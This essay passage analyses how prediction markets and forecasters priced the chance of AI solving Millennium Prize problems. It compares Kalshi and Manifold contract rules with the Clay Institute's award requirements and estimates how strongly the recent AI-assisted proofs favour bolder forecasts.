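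Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* uses the date a proof becomes public, so traders don't have to wait for a journal to publish it. The market was at 3% in April 2026 and should resolve No. That result would show that traders were right to doubt OpenAI would do it, but not whether they expected a proof from someone else.

### Kalshi's contracts on the prize itself

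For comparison, Kalshi has real-money contracts with successive deadlines on when the Clay Mathematics Institute will next award a Millennium Prize. The rule in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* requires an official announcement from the institute, so a proof, a journal article or a headline is not enough.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires that a solution appear in a suitable refereed publication, that at least two years pass, and that the solution gain general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute may then appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. Because of the two-year wait, each Kalshi deadline has a latest possible date for publishing a solution. The table lists those dates beside the June prices and the April prices recorded by Octagon AI.

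| Award before | April 2026 | June 2026 | Latest publication date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 3% | End of 2024 |
| 2028 | 16% | 13% | End of 2025 |
| 2029 | 21% | 33% | End of 2026 |
| 2030 | 33% | 38% | End of 2027 |
| 2035 | 57% | 58% | End of 2032 |

The first two contracts had almost no chance of resolving Yes when people were paying these prices, because no widely accepted solution had appeared in a journal by the end of 2025. Mayland had read the rules and put the chance of a recognised solution by the end of 2027 at 2%. In April a No share on "before 2028" cost 86 cents and was nearly certain to pay a dollar, a return of about 9% a year before fees. Having to lock up money until the contract resolved explains part of that 14-cent gap, but probably not all of it. The series had a total volume of about $71,000 in June, according to Solflare's *Physics & Math*, so few professionals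 would have found it worth their time.

The "before 2029" contract shows how poorly a price can reflect the chance of reaching the milestone in the contract's title. Buyers paid 33 cents in June, and within six months AI had helped to solve two of the problems. Those buyers will still almost certainly lose, because a journal would have to publish one of the proofs before the end of December 2026. Buyers of the 2035 contract could also lose. Mayland notes that seven years passed between publication of the Poincaré proof and the institute's announcement.

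The institute could change all this because it has sole authority to modify or interpret its rules. In early December 2026 it had not decided what to do about the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that conversations were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The rules let the institute award a prize to "one person", divide it among several solvers, or withhold it if it cannot settle who deserves the credit. They also direct it to consider earlier insights on which a solution depends. Credit was a difficult question even without AI. Grigori Perelman, for example, turned down the Poincaré prize partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on.

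OpenAI has said that it will not claim the Navier–Stokes prize, but nobody can apply for a Millennium Prize, and Kalshi's contract pays even if the winner declines the money. A bigger problem for Yes holders is that Kalshi requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". The institute accepts an answer to Navier–Stokes in either direction, and OpenAI proved two of the statements in the official description. But both are statements that the equations can break down, which many people would call a disproof. If Navier–Stokes won the next prize, Yes and No holders could each argue from the wording that the contract should resolve their way.

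Polymarket's contract for 2025, which Struct lists with $50,000 of volume, had looser wording. It would have paid if the institute announced an award "or otherwise" announced that someone had solved a problem. If a 2026 contract used the same rule, traders would now be arguing over whether Bridson's description of the Riemann proof as "an announcement of historic significance" met it.

### How much two surprises prove

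One success cannot refute a 31% forecast, but it is still evidence. Comparing the real forecasts with those of an imaginary bolder forecaster gives an idea of how strong that evidence is. In July 2025, Manifold gave a 31% chance of a solution before 2030, which implies about a 9% chance by 8 September 2026 if the hazard is constant. After Navier–Stokes, the superforecasters gave a 10% chance of another solution by the end of the year. Suppose the bolder forecaster had said 25% instead of 9%, and then 30% instead of 10%.

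| Event | Actual forecast | Bolder forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem by 8 September 2026 | 9% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Someone solves another by the end of 2026 | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 8.3, so the two events favour the bolder forecaster by about eight to one. This comparison is rough because Manifold's rules on publication and autonomy may have kept its price below traders' estimates of AI's abilities. It also depends on numbers chosen after the outcomes were known. A forecaster who had said 15% both times would be favoured by only 2.5 to one.

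Both surprises happened mainly because AI became good at research mathematics much faster than people expected. The two surprises can still count separately because the superforecasters made the second forecast after seeing the first result. They could have adjusted for this faster progress, but they did not adjust enough.

The forecasts from before September can't be counted as independent. Manifold's three deadlines, its two year-range markets and Metaculus' date question all leaned towards later dates, so a single surprise counted against all six. Multiplying a ratio of 2.8 for each would give odds of almost 500 to one from what is really one observation.

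Some traders had priced in a shared cause for different proofs. In Manifold's *Will the first valid proofs of the Collatz Conjecture*, traders bet on whether that proof and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis will come within 12 months of each other. If the two dates were independent and equally likely to fall at any time over 25 years, the chance would be about 8%, but the market price was 45%. The market had only 12 traders, so this is weak evidence, but a price above 8% makes sense because an AI that can prove one famous conjecture has a better chance of proving another.

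Forecasters also deserve a little credit for the years in which nothing happened. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* was at 0.8% for a solution before July 2025, and Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* was at 1% in the last month of 2025. Neither happened. But a bolder forecaster who had said 5% each time would have done almost as well, and including these two questions lowers the odds only from 8.3 to about 7.7.

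Selection is a more serious problem, because people are discussing these forecasts only after the proofs arrived early. A fair test would include AI milestones that forecasters expected too soon. Good calibration in other areas doesn't show that AI forecasts are well calibrated either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions, which found that forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

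Someone who in 2025 saw a 25% chance that forecasts of AI in mathematics were too slow by this much should now put it at roughly 70%. Forecasts could also be too fast. If P versus NP is still open at the end of 2027, people who paid more than 50 cents for a resolution by then will have expected it too early.
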